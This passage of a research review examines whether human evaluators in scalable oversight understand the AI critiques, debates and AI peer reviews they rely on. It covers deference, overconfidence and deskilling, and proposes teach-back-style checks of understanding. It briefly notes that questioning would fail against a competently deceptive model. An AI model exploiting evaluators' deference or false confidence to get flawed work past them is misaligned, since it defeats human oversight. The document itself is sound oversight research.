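Sloman and Rabb (2016) tested whether people feel they understand something better when they believe others understand it. They used made-up phenomena, so participants could not know anything about them. People rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible. This increase could only come from the belief that somebody else had the answer. Work by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) similarly suggests that people think they know more about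 something if they believe they can readily look it up online.

This tendency has practical advantages. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people get by with very sparse explanations because they can rely on a division of cognitive labour, in which others know the details. Someone who can find out within seconds how a valve works has little reason to memorise it. The mistake is counting this access as one's own understanding, and it becomes serious when the person's job is to judge independently of the source.

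An AI critic is an unusually convenient source of explanations for evaluators in scalable oversight, since it can answer any follow-up question immediately. Evaluators may feel that they understand a critique partly because they could ask the critic to explain it. If Sloman and Rabb's result carries over, merely telling evaluators that experts have confirmed a critique would also make them feel that they understand it better, even though the critique is unchanged. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of deep understanding will increase as outside information becomes easier to access. It also warns that people may assume a source has given them a deep explanation when the explanation is shallow.

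### Better scores and worse self-assessment with AI

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models' predictions understandable. Non-technical users felt they understood a model less after the researchers examined their understanding. The study's explanations showed how much each input had contributed to a prediction. In newer experiments, people work with a language model that answers in ordinary prose, which is much closer to what an AI critic does.

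*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) is the largest direct test of self-assessment. In its first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o in a window beside the questions. They had to send it at least one prompt per problem, with no upper limit. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right.

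People who used AI solved about 13 of 20 problems on average, roughly three more than a comparison sample from an earlier study who had worked without it. But on average they thought they had solved about 17.

People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged themselves less accurately. Similarly, music and physics students were less well calibrated in the subject they knew best. This is a problem for oversight, since most people who evaluate AI work will know a lot about AI.

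The first study was limited by its comparison group, which came from older research. In the second, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 452 people, included their own group without AI, and paid participants for accurate estimates. The results were similar, so people did not overestimate their scores just because they hadn't bothered to think about them.

These participants estimated their joint score with ChatGPT, not their own understanding, so they may have overrated ChatGPT rather than themselves. This distinction matters less for an evaluator, because a verdict reached with a critic's help is also a joint product. An evaluator who agrees with a critique and is sure of the verdict could be mistaken about the critic's contribution or their own.

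In the literature review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) proposes that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, which AI improves much faster than it improves their knowledge. The review has no new data, but it covers an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this also holds for critiques, evaluators will find a long critique more convincing than a short one with the same content.

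### What people can do once the AI is gone

People who use AI could rate themselves too highly simply because they are bad at estimating scores. It is more informative to take the AI away and test what they can do alone. *How AI impacts skill formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), did this with a small sample of people learning a new programming library. Those who had learned with AI help did worse on the later test, although the result depended on how they had used the help.

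Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them, while the control group solved 74%. The AI users also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

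The first trial had a flaw that probably exaggerated this gap. Liu and colleagues excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so the remaining control group was stronger. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a pretest before the AI became available. The AI group then solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, a smaller but still significant gap, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third trial used reading comprehension questions, the task most similar to reading a critique, and the rates were 76% for the AI group and 89% for the control group.

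How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems afterwards. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect what kind of person asks for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

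Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, got a different result with a similar task and 704 people. Their assistant gave guidance by default and a full solution only when explicitly asked. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then took a test of six new ones without help. Those who had practised with the assistant scored 62%, and those who had practised alone scored 65%. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant was harmless.

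| Trial | Task | People compared | Score without help, after practising with AI | Score without help, after practising alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, trial 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, trial 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, trial 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Maier and colleagues | Fractions | 283 | 62% | 65% (not significant) |

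The mixed results fit the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) that AI help often improves immediate performance but leaves later performance without it flat or reduced, depending on the design. Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less damage because people had to ask for complete answers, and fewer than 40% of those who had it without any further intervention ever did. By contrast, an AI critique identifies the flaw and explains it whether or not the evaluator would have preferred a hint, so an evaluator who reads many critiques may get little practice at finding flaws.

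Maier and colleagues also tested two ways of getting people to rely less on the assistant. In some groups, participants received an AI-written note after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. This feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, although the 95% confidence interval just included no effect (odds ratio 1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The other method was a points system that gave less credit for answers obtained with more help. It did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. People in that group used the assistant less overall, but when they did, they mostly still asked for the whole answer.

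The feedback improved people's test scores but not their ability to judge themselves. Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurate these predictions were or in how strongly confidence was linked to correct answers. In an earlier field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help scored 17% worse on the later exam than students who had practised without it, and they did not notice that they had learned less.

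Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they could tell how often they had been wrong. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people rated their confidence and moved on to the next problem without learning whether they were right. Evaluators of AI work are usually in the same position, because outside an experiment nobody tells them whether the critique they accepted was right.

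## Do evaluators who are shown AI critiques understand them?

The research on factual texts, zippers and fraction problems gives good reason to expect that evaluators will overestimate how well they understood a critique. A much smaller group of experiments had people judge AI work with the help of AI critiques, arguments or debates. The researchers measured how many flaws people found, how often they reached the right answer, how confident they were and how long they took. Alice and Bob could get identical results on all four measures. A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no experiment that tested whether evaluators understood the critiques they had read.

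The experiments still contain clues, mostly about a simpler explanation for good results, which is that evaluators defer to the AI.

### Counting flaws and bugs

Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that evaluators shown AI critiques listed 50% more flaws, but an evaluator can list a flaw just by agreeing with the model that it is one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to critique. If this continues, evaluators will depend on the critic for more and more flaws that they could not have found alone.

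McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's code critics on code with planted bugs. This gave them a stricter measure, because they knew what a good critique had to mention. It is a sound way to test the critic, but it doesn't show whether a person without a description of the bug would have understood the critique.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues let people talk to a language model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. People using the model did better than people or the model alone, both on questions of factual knowledge and on questions about long texts. Bowman and colleagues thought people's strategies, such as cross-examining the model, contributed to this.

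Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who reached the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a second dataset from the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, we would expect the people who reached the right answer to have sent more messages. On the questions about texts, the number of messages made no difference.

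They suggest that people may have answered a factual question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates an argument. Suppose each question has two options, and a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. Alone, this person scores 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. If the model is right 75% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%.

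The reanalysis can't prove that people deferred to the model. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. But if deference does explain the gains, they will shrink as models improve. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the pair will be only as accurate as the model alone.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions on topics most participants would know little about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right for exactly 75% of the questions, so anyone who always sided with it would score 75%. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

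The AI models date from 2023. The first experiment used GPT-3.5, according to the paper's method section and appendix, though the introduction lists GPT-4. The second used GPT-4. Current models would probably get many more of these questions right, but that would give people even more reason to defer to them.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, and the AI was wrong about one of the four. They first estimated how likely each answer was. They then questioned the AI freely and gave a final probability, spending about seven minutes on each question in total. Half of them also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, before the conversation.

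Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the AI's own 75%. The average probability they gave to the AI's preferred answer rose from about 53% to 81%. They moved towards that answer less when it was wrong, so they were not deferring blindly.

Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy (73% for people who read them, 69% for the others). But people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate than the others on the questions that the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs replication. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better), probably because trusting a system that is right three times out of four gives better scores on average.

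The questions that the AI got wrong are the most informative, because deferring leads to the wrong answer. There were 192 such cases, one per participant, and people gave the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. They would have done better by tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out how these people had succeeded:

| What happened | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
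| The AI supported the right answer this time, although it had given the wrong one when asked beforehand | 20 |
| The person apparently entered the opposite of the answer they meant | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer, or asked an outside source | 2 |
| The person learned nothing useful from the AI | 6 |
| The person caught the AI in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both | 40 |

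So the person clearly benefited from questioning the AI in 40 of the 192 cases, or 21%. Even in some of these 40, the person may have understood little about the subject. Someone who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers learns that the AI is unreliable here, but not what is wrong with its argument. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

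The experiment included comprehension questions about the instructions. For example, people had to say why it can be useful to reset the conversation, and whether a problem with the argument for answer A means that answer B must be correct (it doesn't). People who got too many of these questions wrong could not take part. There were no comprehension questions to check whether participants had understood the AI's argument about contract law.

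### More research, more confidence

People in the first experiment had little chance to check anything, because they had seven minutes and their only source was an unreliable AI. The second experiment gave participants more time and internet access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first probability, read the AI's written answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which the AI had written to help them check its answer.

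The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. In the first wave of 67 freelancers, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer, but that wave had only 39 people.

More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the wave with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

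One of their Lojban questions shows how this can happen. It asked which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed only in the verb for crying. The AI's answer began by explaining that the opening words, identical in both, meant "At the funeral, I", and its list of research questions suggested checking this. Someone who did so would find that the AI was right and might trust it more, although the opening words can't help anyone choose between the translations. In the example from the first section, an evaluator could likewise confirm in the log that the system ran its method 20 times, as the critic said, and feel that they had verified the critique.

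Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the task with only web searches, and they scored 73% on average. The three groups were almost equally accurate, but their members probably worked in very different ways. Scores in the group without AI had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and its best two people, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers. Among the freelancers who saw the AI's answers without the list, the standard deviation was only 4 points. If each of them had answered 48 questions independently, with a 74% chance of being right each time, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points.

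Scores this similar suggest that people were mostly giving the same answers as one another, as they would if they followed the same AI. They could also be similar because everyone found the same questions easy, but then the group without AI should have been more uniform too. (With ten people, that group is too small to say much more.)

An average accuracy of 74% is therefore very weak evidence of what the evaluators understood. Participants wrote down how they had reached their conclusions. In the second experiment this was optional at first, with a $100 payment for doing it throughout, and later compulsory. A lawyer or surgeon could have scored these notes for whether the writer had understood the issue, but Recchia and colleagues report no such scores.

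### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can supervise an AI by judging its critiques of its own critiques. The idea is that if checking an answer is easier than producing one, checking a critique may be easier still, and so on. The 32 participants all had a bachelor's degree, and most had worked full time labelling data.

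First, people judged other people's work on five exams of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered the questions from scratch. Others read two of these answers before giving their own, and still others also read two critiques comparing the answers. Accuracy rose at each step. In mathematics it went from 66% to 83% to 91%, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.2 to 3.9 to 4.0. Two of the exams had another round, in which accuracy rose again.

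They also calculated how accurate people would have been if they had gone with the majority of the earlier verdicts. In mathematics, this would have given 81% at the stage where people scored 91%. This is good evidence that people weren't only deferring, but they could have gained the extra accuracy by solving the problem themselves with the help of the worked solutions in front of them.

The experiment with AI is closer to scalable oversight. A small (7B) and a large (72B) version of the Qwen2.5 language model wrote the answers, critiques and critiques of critiques. The questions came from a mathematics exam and an English exam that were too hard for most of the participants. The table gives the evaluators' accuracy, with their average confidence out of 5 in brackets.

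| Exam and AI model | Working alone | After reading two AI answers | Also reading AI critiques | Also reading critiques of those critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, small model | 44% (2.2) | 53% (2.6) | 56% (3.2) | 55% (3.1) |
| Mathematics, large model | 44% (2.2) | 69% (3.4) | 70% (3.6) | 66% (3.5) |
| English, small model | 34% (3.2) | 59% (3.8) | 67% (3.8) | 64% (3.8) |
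| English, large model | 34% (3.2) | 67% (3.9) | 64% (3.9) | 72% (3.8) |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers, before people had read any AI critiques. Critiques then changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, and critiques of critiques lowered it in three of the four cases. The percentages are consistent with 64 answers per cell, which would make those three drops one, three and two questions. The drops and most of the gains from critiques could be due to chance. These four rows are not enough to support Wen and colleagues' conclusion that recursive critique makes human oversight effective.

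Deferring to the model could explain much of the improvement from seeing its answers. On the mathematics exam, the large model's answers were right 63% of the time. Someone who copied one of them at random would go from 44% to 63%, which is about four fifths of the gain people made. On the English exam, copying the large model would account for about 95% of the gain. Copying the small model in mathematics would account for only a quarter, because that model was hardly better than the participants.

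People who do better than the answers they were given must be adding something, so this part of the gain is more interesting. But they may do so without understanding any critique. For example, if two AI answers disagree, a person may remember enough school mathematics to see which one is wrong.

The confidence ratings don't help settle this. People working alone were much more confident in English (3.2) than in mathematics (2.2), although they got fewer English questions right. The English questions tested reading comprehension, where a plausible answer is easy to find, whereas people who can't solve a mathematics problem usually notice. Reading AI output raised confidence on both exams. People also tended to finish faster after reading it. On the English exam, they took 22 minutes per question alone and 15 to 18 minutes with AI output. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the task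 became easier, but people who trust what they read also finish sooner.

### Experiments that make deference useless

Researchers can design an experiment so that evaluators can't do well just by deferring to one AI. In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers and the evaluator chooses between them, so there is no single AI to follow. In a comparison called consultancy, one AI argues for an answer the researchers assigned it. That answer is wrong half the time, so an evaluator who always agrees with the AI scores 50%.

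According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that evaluators agreed more often with a stronger consultant, which made their verdicts less accurate. In practice, however, evaluators will usually face an AI that argues for the answer it prefers, and deferring to it will often be right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human evaluators and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten this arrangement.

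*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a newer debate experiment designed so that evaluators would not already know the answers. The researchers recorded people's beliefs before and after the debate, and how often people changed from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and people who were very confident afterwards were right more often than the others. Debate had mixed effects on weak AI models in the same role.

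The experiment also covered related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to measuring understanding, because people who had learned something general from a debate should also do better on related subtopics. The p-value was 1.0, probably after a correction for multiple tests, so the data provide no statistical support for the paper's description of the result as a transfer of the benefit. Right answers on related subtopics also don't prove understanding, because people can reach them by luck or by trusting the more persuasive side.

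### Scientists reading AI reviews

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the subject, and experts may understand critiques much better. The best evidence on experts comes from scientific peer review, where AI critics now comment on entire research papers.

In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists, who worked in the papers' subfields, judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

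These ratings record which criticisms the experts accepted, and they probably understood most of them, given their expertise. But the ratings don't show whether an expert worked through a criticism before marking it "correct". The experts spent 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism, and some of the criticisms are demanding.

One AI criticism concerned a program for simulating molecules. The program repeatedly solves an equation using a table of numbers called a matrix, and the AI objected that the solver can fail when parts of the matrix nearly duplicate one another. It quoted the paper, a few lines of the program's code and a warning from the software library's documentation. Anyone can confirm these quotations in a few minutes, but they don't show whether the matrix came close enough to this state in the reported simulations for the objection to matter. The first section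 described this gap between a fact that an evaluator can look up and its link to the conclusion.

Kim and colleagues also released a benchmark that automatically applies the experts' criteria to AI reviewers. It probably treats the experts' ratings as the right answers. If so, any criticism that an expert accepted without understanding will count as good in every later test that uses the benchmark.

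When an expert is unsure about an AI's criticism, agreement from a second AI is probably weaker evidence than agreement from a second human. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issues in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This overlap suggests that a second AI would assess the paper much as the first did, though it doesn't show that the two would make the same mistakes.

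Other work on AI reviews relies on what users say about them. For example, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports ratings from 38 sessions in which researchers uploaded their own manuscripts to an AI reviewing system. The researchers rated how helpful and how critical the reviews were, how much the reviews improved the manuscript, and whether they would use the system again. Researchers know their own papers better than anyone, so they are well placed to spot a wrong criticism. But these ratings are self-reports that also reflect how pleasant a review was to read, and the users preferred criticism that was framed constructively.

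### Four people who read the same critique

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried out a system in which people supervise an AI reviewer. They used one paper that a major AI conference had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a score. Four other researchers, three of whom worked on AI security, read the critique and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, which are just below or just above the conference's threshold for acceptance.

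We can't tell whether the critique made people's opinions converge, because nobody asked the four new researchers for a score before they read it. The scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8 came from different people, who had reviewed the paper itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have pulled everyone towards the middle.

Only two of the four evaluators consulted the paper, and both gave it a 5. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought the arrangement improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the AI's critique might be biased. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when scoring it from its own critique, so the critique did not have to lead to a score of 5 or 6.

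A result from one paper and four people can show that something is possible and worth testing, but not how often it happens or why. This one shows that people are willing to score a paper based on an AI critique without opening the paper. It can't show whether the four understood the critique and agreed with it or only accepted its overall tone. A larger experiment could test this by giving some people the same points in a harsher or milder tone. If the scores changed with the tone, people would be reacting to something other than the flaws.

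Each of the four also wrote a justification for their score. As with the notes from Recchia's freelancers, the analysis doesn't use these justifications to check what the writers understood.

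## Does explaining a flaw back in one's own words show that it was understood?

Recchia's freelancers and the four researchers who scored the rejected paper all explained their verdicts in writing, but nobody reported using those explanations to check the writers' understanding. Hospitals do this kind of check with a routine called teach-back, in which a doctor or nurse asks patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. The evidence on teach-back comes from patients and parents, and none of the trials below involved AI critiques.

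Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, a systematic review, describe it as a loop:

1. The nurse explains something, for example which symptoms should bring the patient back to the hospital.
2. The nurse asks the patient to explain it in their own words, or to demonstrate it if it is a skill such as using an inhaler.
3. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the nurse explains that part again.
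4. The nurse asks again, and goes on until the patient gets it right.

A flow chart in Med-IQ's *Shared Decision Making Tools* adds that the nurse should break the information into small pieces and use different words the second time. In a small study in Talevski and colleagues' review, 86% of 42 patients could use their inhaler correctly after one round, and all could after two.

Clinicians use teach-back, in which patients explain information back in their own words, to check how clearly they explained it, and do not present it as an exam for the patient. An organisation using it on evaluators would want to know both whether the critique was clear and whether the evaluator understood it. Only the first attempt counts for that purpose, because someone who gets the explanation right after two corrections may have understood the critique by then or may be repeating the corrections.

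### Recall, understanding and behaviour

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The first 239 had the usual conversation with the doctor. The researchers then trained the nurses, and the next 244 also did teach-back with a nurse after the doctor left. A researcher asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back, and scored each answer from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension).

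Right after the conversation, 49.0% of the patients without teach-back fell short on at least one question, compared with 11.9% of those with it. When the researchers phoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes.

The study was not a randomised trial, and nothing suggests that the researcher who scored the answers was unaware of each patient's group. A bigger problem is that the nurse had just taken the teach-back patients through the same four topics the researcher then asked about, so they had rehearsed the test. Their advantage fell from 37 percentage points to 19 within days, mostly because they forgot things.

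Teach-back also improved recall in other trials, at least for a while. Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, nine of them randomised, and 19 reported positive results. But 11 measured their outcomes immediately, and the reviewers rated seven as weak. In one emergency department, patients recalled 82.1% of their instructions with teach-back and 70.0% without it. In a study of 171 people with diabetes, teach-back improved immediate recall, but the advantage was gone two weeks later.

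Nineteen successes out of 20 is suspiciously good, especially for outcomes as different as hospital readmissions and the happiness of women with breast cancer. Talevski and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished failures. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reports that a newer meta-analysis of randomised trials by Vick and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge.

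Whether teach-back improves understanding is less clear, because the trials often measure something close to recall and call it comprehension. A randomised trial with 408 emergency patients who had limited health literacy found that teach-back improved comprehension of medication, self-care and follow-up instructions, but not of the other information. In the Delft study, a patient with a plaster cast could get full marks for repeating that numb fingers are a reason to come back. A patient who understood that a tight cast can cut off the blood supply would also know to come back if their fingers turned blue, but the researchers did not ask questions that tested this understanding.

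Whether teach-back improves later behaviour is a separate question. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 parents and other caregivers, and found moderately certain evidence that programmes including teach-back help them give children the right dose of medicine. Most of these programmes also included aids such as pictograms, demonstrations and dosing tools, any of which could explain the improvement. One trial isolated teach-back by giving 85 caregivers the same visual guide to how much toothpaste a small child needs, and adding teach-back for about half of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to the right amount.

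*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found fairly consistent improvements in knowledge and self-care but mixed results for readmissions. Even a clear change in behaviour would be weak evidence of understanding, since a parent can measure the right dose without knowing why it is right. The equivalent for an evaluator is giving the right verdict on a critique, as Alice did.

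### Why repeating the message isn't enough

Air traffic control has a procedure that resembles teach-back but tests whether an instruction was heard correctly, not whether it was understood. When a controller gives a pilot a height, a heading or a runway, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. This read-back rule is good at catching misheard numbers. It usually doesn't need to test understanding, because the pilot only needs to carry out the instruction.

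Explaining a flaw back in one's own words doesn't always show that it was understood. Before the Tenerife disaster of 1977, which killed 583 people, a KLM co-pilot correctly read back the route his plane was to follow after takeoff. But the captain was already starting to take off, and the controller had not cleared them to do so. The read-back showed that the crew had heard the route, but not that they understood the message didn't clear them to take off.

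Teach-back asks patients to use their own words to avoid this problem, but paraphrasing is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. As the first section explained, someone with only a textbase can rephrase a causal claim without knowing how the cause produces the effect. A grader therefore has to look for something in the explanation that the critique did not supply.

### Three explanations of the best of 20 runs

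Suppose three evaluators have read the critique from the first section, which states that reporting the best of 20 runs inflates the 1.9-point gap but doesn't explain why. A grader asks each evaluator to explain the flaw.

Alice writes, "They cherry-picked. They trained their own model 20 times and only reported the best result, but they trained the baseline only once. That makes the improvement look bigger than it is."

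Carol writes: "If you train the same model twice you get two different scores, because part of it is chance. With 20 tries you'll probably get lucky at some point, and the baseline had only one try. So the new method is no better than the baseline."

Bob writes: "Scores for the same method vary by about a point from run to run. The best of 20 runs is mostly the luckiest one, so I'd expect its score to be nearly two points too high. The baseline's one score could be off in either direction, so luck could explain the whole gap. The method may still be better, but to know that we'd need the average of all 20 runs and more than one run of the baseline."

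Alice's answer is accurate and in her own words, and a nurse doing teach-back would probably accept it. A short rubric shows what it lacks. (The rubric follows from what it means to understand a flaw, and nobody has tested it.)

| What the explanation should cover | An answer that earns the point | Alice | Carol | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was done | The system reported its best of 20 runs and ran the baseline once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
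| Why it biases the result | Scores vary by chance, and picking the highest one picks out good luck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How large the effect is | About as large as the reported gap, if scores vary by about a point | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What would remove it | Comparing averages over several runs of each method | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Graders shouldn't insist on 1.87. "Nearly two points" is enough, and so is saying that the effect could be as large as the gap. Carol understands the mechanism but has no idea how large its effect is, which is probably why she goes too far and concludes that the new method is no better.

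Alice may know more than she wrote, so the grader should ask a follow-up question before concluding that she doesn't understand. A good question would be, "Suppose all 20 scores had been within 0.1 points of each other. Would it still matter that the system reported the highest?" Someone who has learned only that picking the best run is wrong will say yes, because the system still picked it. Bob will say it hardly matters, since picking the best score can then add at most 0.1 points.

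A less useful question is whether the comparison would be fair if the baseline had also been run 20 times and its best score reported. It would be roughly fair, because luck would then inflate both scores by about the same amount. But Alice could answer correctly just because treating both methods alike sounds fair. Whichever question the grader uses, they should also ask for the reason behind the answer.

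The rubric is seriously limited because a critique can contain all four answers. If the AI critic had explained that scores vary, that the best of 20 comes out about 1.87 points too high and that averages would solve the problem, Alice could have earned four points by rephrasing it. As critiques become more complete, explaining them back becomes weaker evidence of understanding, and the test depends more on the follow-up question.

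### Can a grader tell who understood?

All this assumes that a reader can tell from what someone writes whether they understood. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* tested that assumption with 14 Dutch teachers and their sixth-grade pupils, who were about 12 years old. The pupils read six texts of about 300 words and answered five multiple-choice questions on each. Before the test, a third of them wrote down keywords for each text, a third wrote summaries and a third wrote nothing. The teachers, who had the texts and the questions, saw what each pupil had written and estimated that pupil's score on each text.

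The teachers were no better than chance at telling which texts a particular pupil had understood better (average gamma −0.02, based on 232 pupils). Gamma was 0.04 when they could read summaries, 0.00 with keywords and −0.09 with nothing to read, but the differences were not significant.

Teachers' judgements of how well pupils were doing did correlate with the pupils' results, at 0.63 across 75 earlier studies. But knowing who is a good student doesn't help much in telling which text that student misread. It may even get in the way, because a teacher can rely on their opinion of the pupil and hardly look at the summary. A grader who thinks highly of Alice might judge her explanation the same way.

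In a second experiment, 15 teachers judged work by 20 of the pupils without seeing their names. Gamma rose to 0.23 for keywords, meaning the teachers put about 6 in 10 pairs of texts in the right order. For summaries it was −0.10, slightly worse than guessing. The teachers also became too pessimistic. On average, they expected pupils who had written summaries to get 1.8 of the 5 questions right, but the pupils got 2.9. Some pupils evidently knew more than the teachers could tell from their summaries, which averaged 30 words.

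The researchers found several possible reasons for these poor results:

- In the first experiment, the teachers gave higher estimates when a pupil's list contained more wrong keywords. They may not have checked the lists carefully, or not have known the texts well enough themselves.
- When the researchers asked the teachers in the second experiment what they had looked at, most mentioned main ideas, but some also mentioned length, spelling or sentence structure. Only one had considered whether the work would help the pupil answer the test questions.
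- Two raters with written instructions agreed on how to classify only 68% of the ideas in the summaries. The researchers then revised the instructions, and agreement was 66%.

The last result suggests that a rubric may not solve the problem. Raters agreed much more often about keywords (86%), so four short answers are probably easier to grade consistently than one paragraph. But even with consistent grading, the number of main ideas among a pupil's keywords did not predict which tests the pupil did well on.

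An evaluator's explanation should be easier to judge than a 12-year-old's summary. The pupils' tests were also short and unreliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.24 and 0.45, which limits how accurate any teacher's judgments could have been. The questions mostly asked for facts stated in the texts, so they measured the textbase more than the situation model. Research on college students, which the study cites, found that the number of ideas in a summary and its overlap with a model summary did correlate with the writer's test score. This suggests that graders should compare explanations with a model answer, and it doesn't support grading by an overall impression of whether the writer understood.

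### What the explainer learns

According to the study, keywords helped the teachers so little because writing them mainly informs the writer. A reader notices when it is hard to remember what a text was about, but the teacher sees only the finished list.

Fukaya's experiments, published in 2013, support the idea that trying to explain a text matters. College students read five texts, rated how well they understood each one and took tests. Some students explained the texts, while others expected to but never did. The ratings of students who explained the texts matched their test results better than the ratings of those who only expected to, or of a control group.

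This seems to conflict with the experiments on zippers and snow, in which people who explained one item came to doubt their understanding of all the others. But they re-rated the others without trying to explain them, whereas someone who has tried to explain several texts can compare how the attempts went. If that is the reason for the difference, Alice would have to explain all four critiques of the classifier before her ratings were much use for deciding which to reread.

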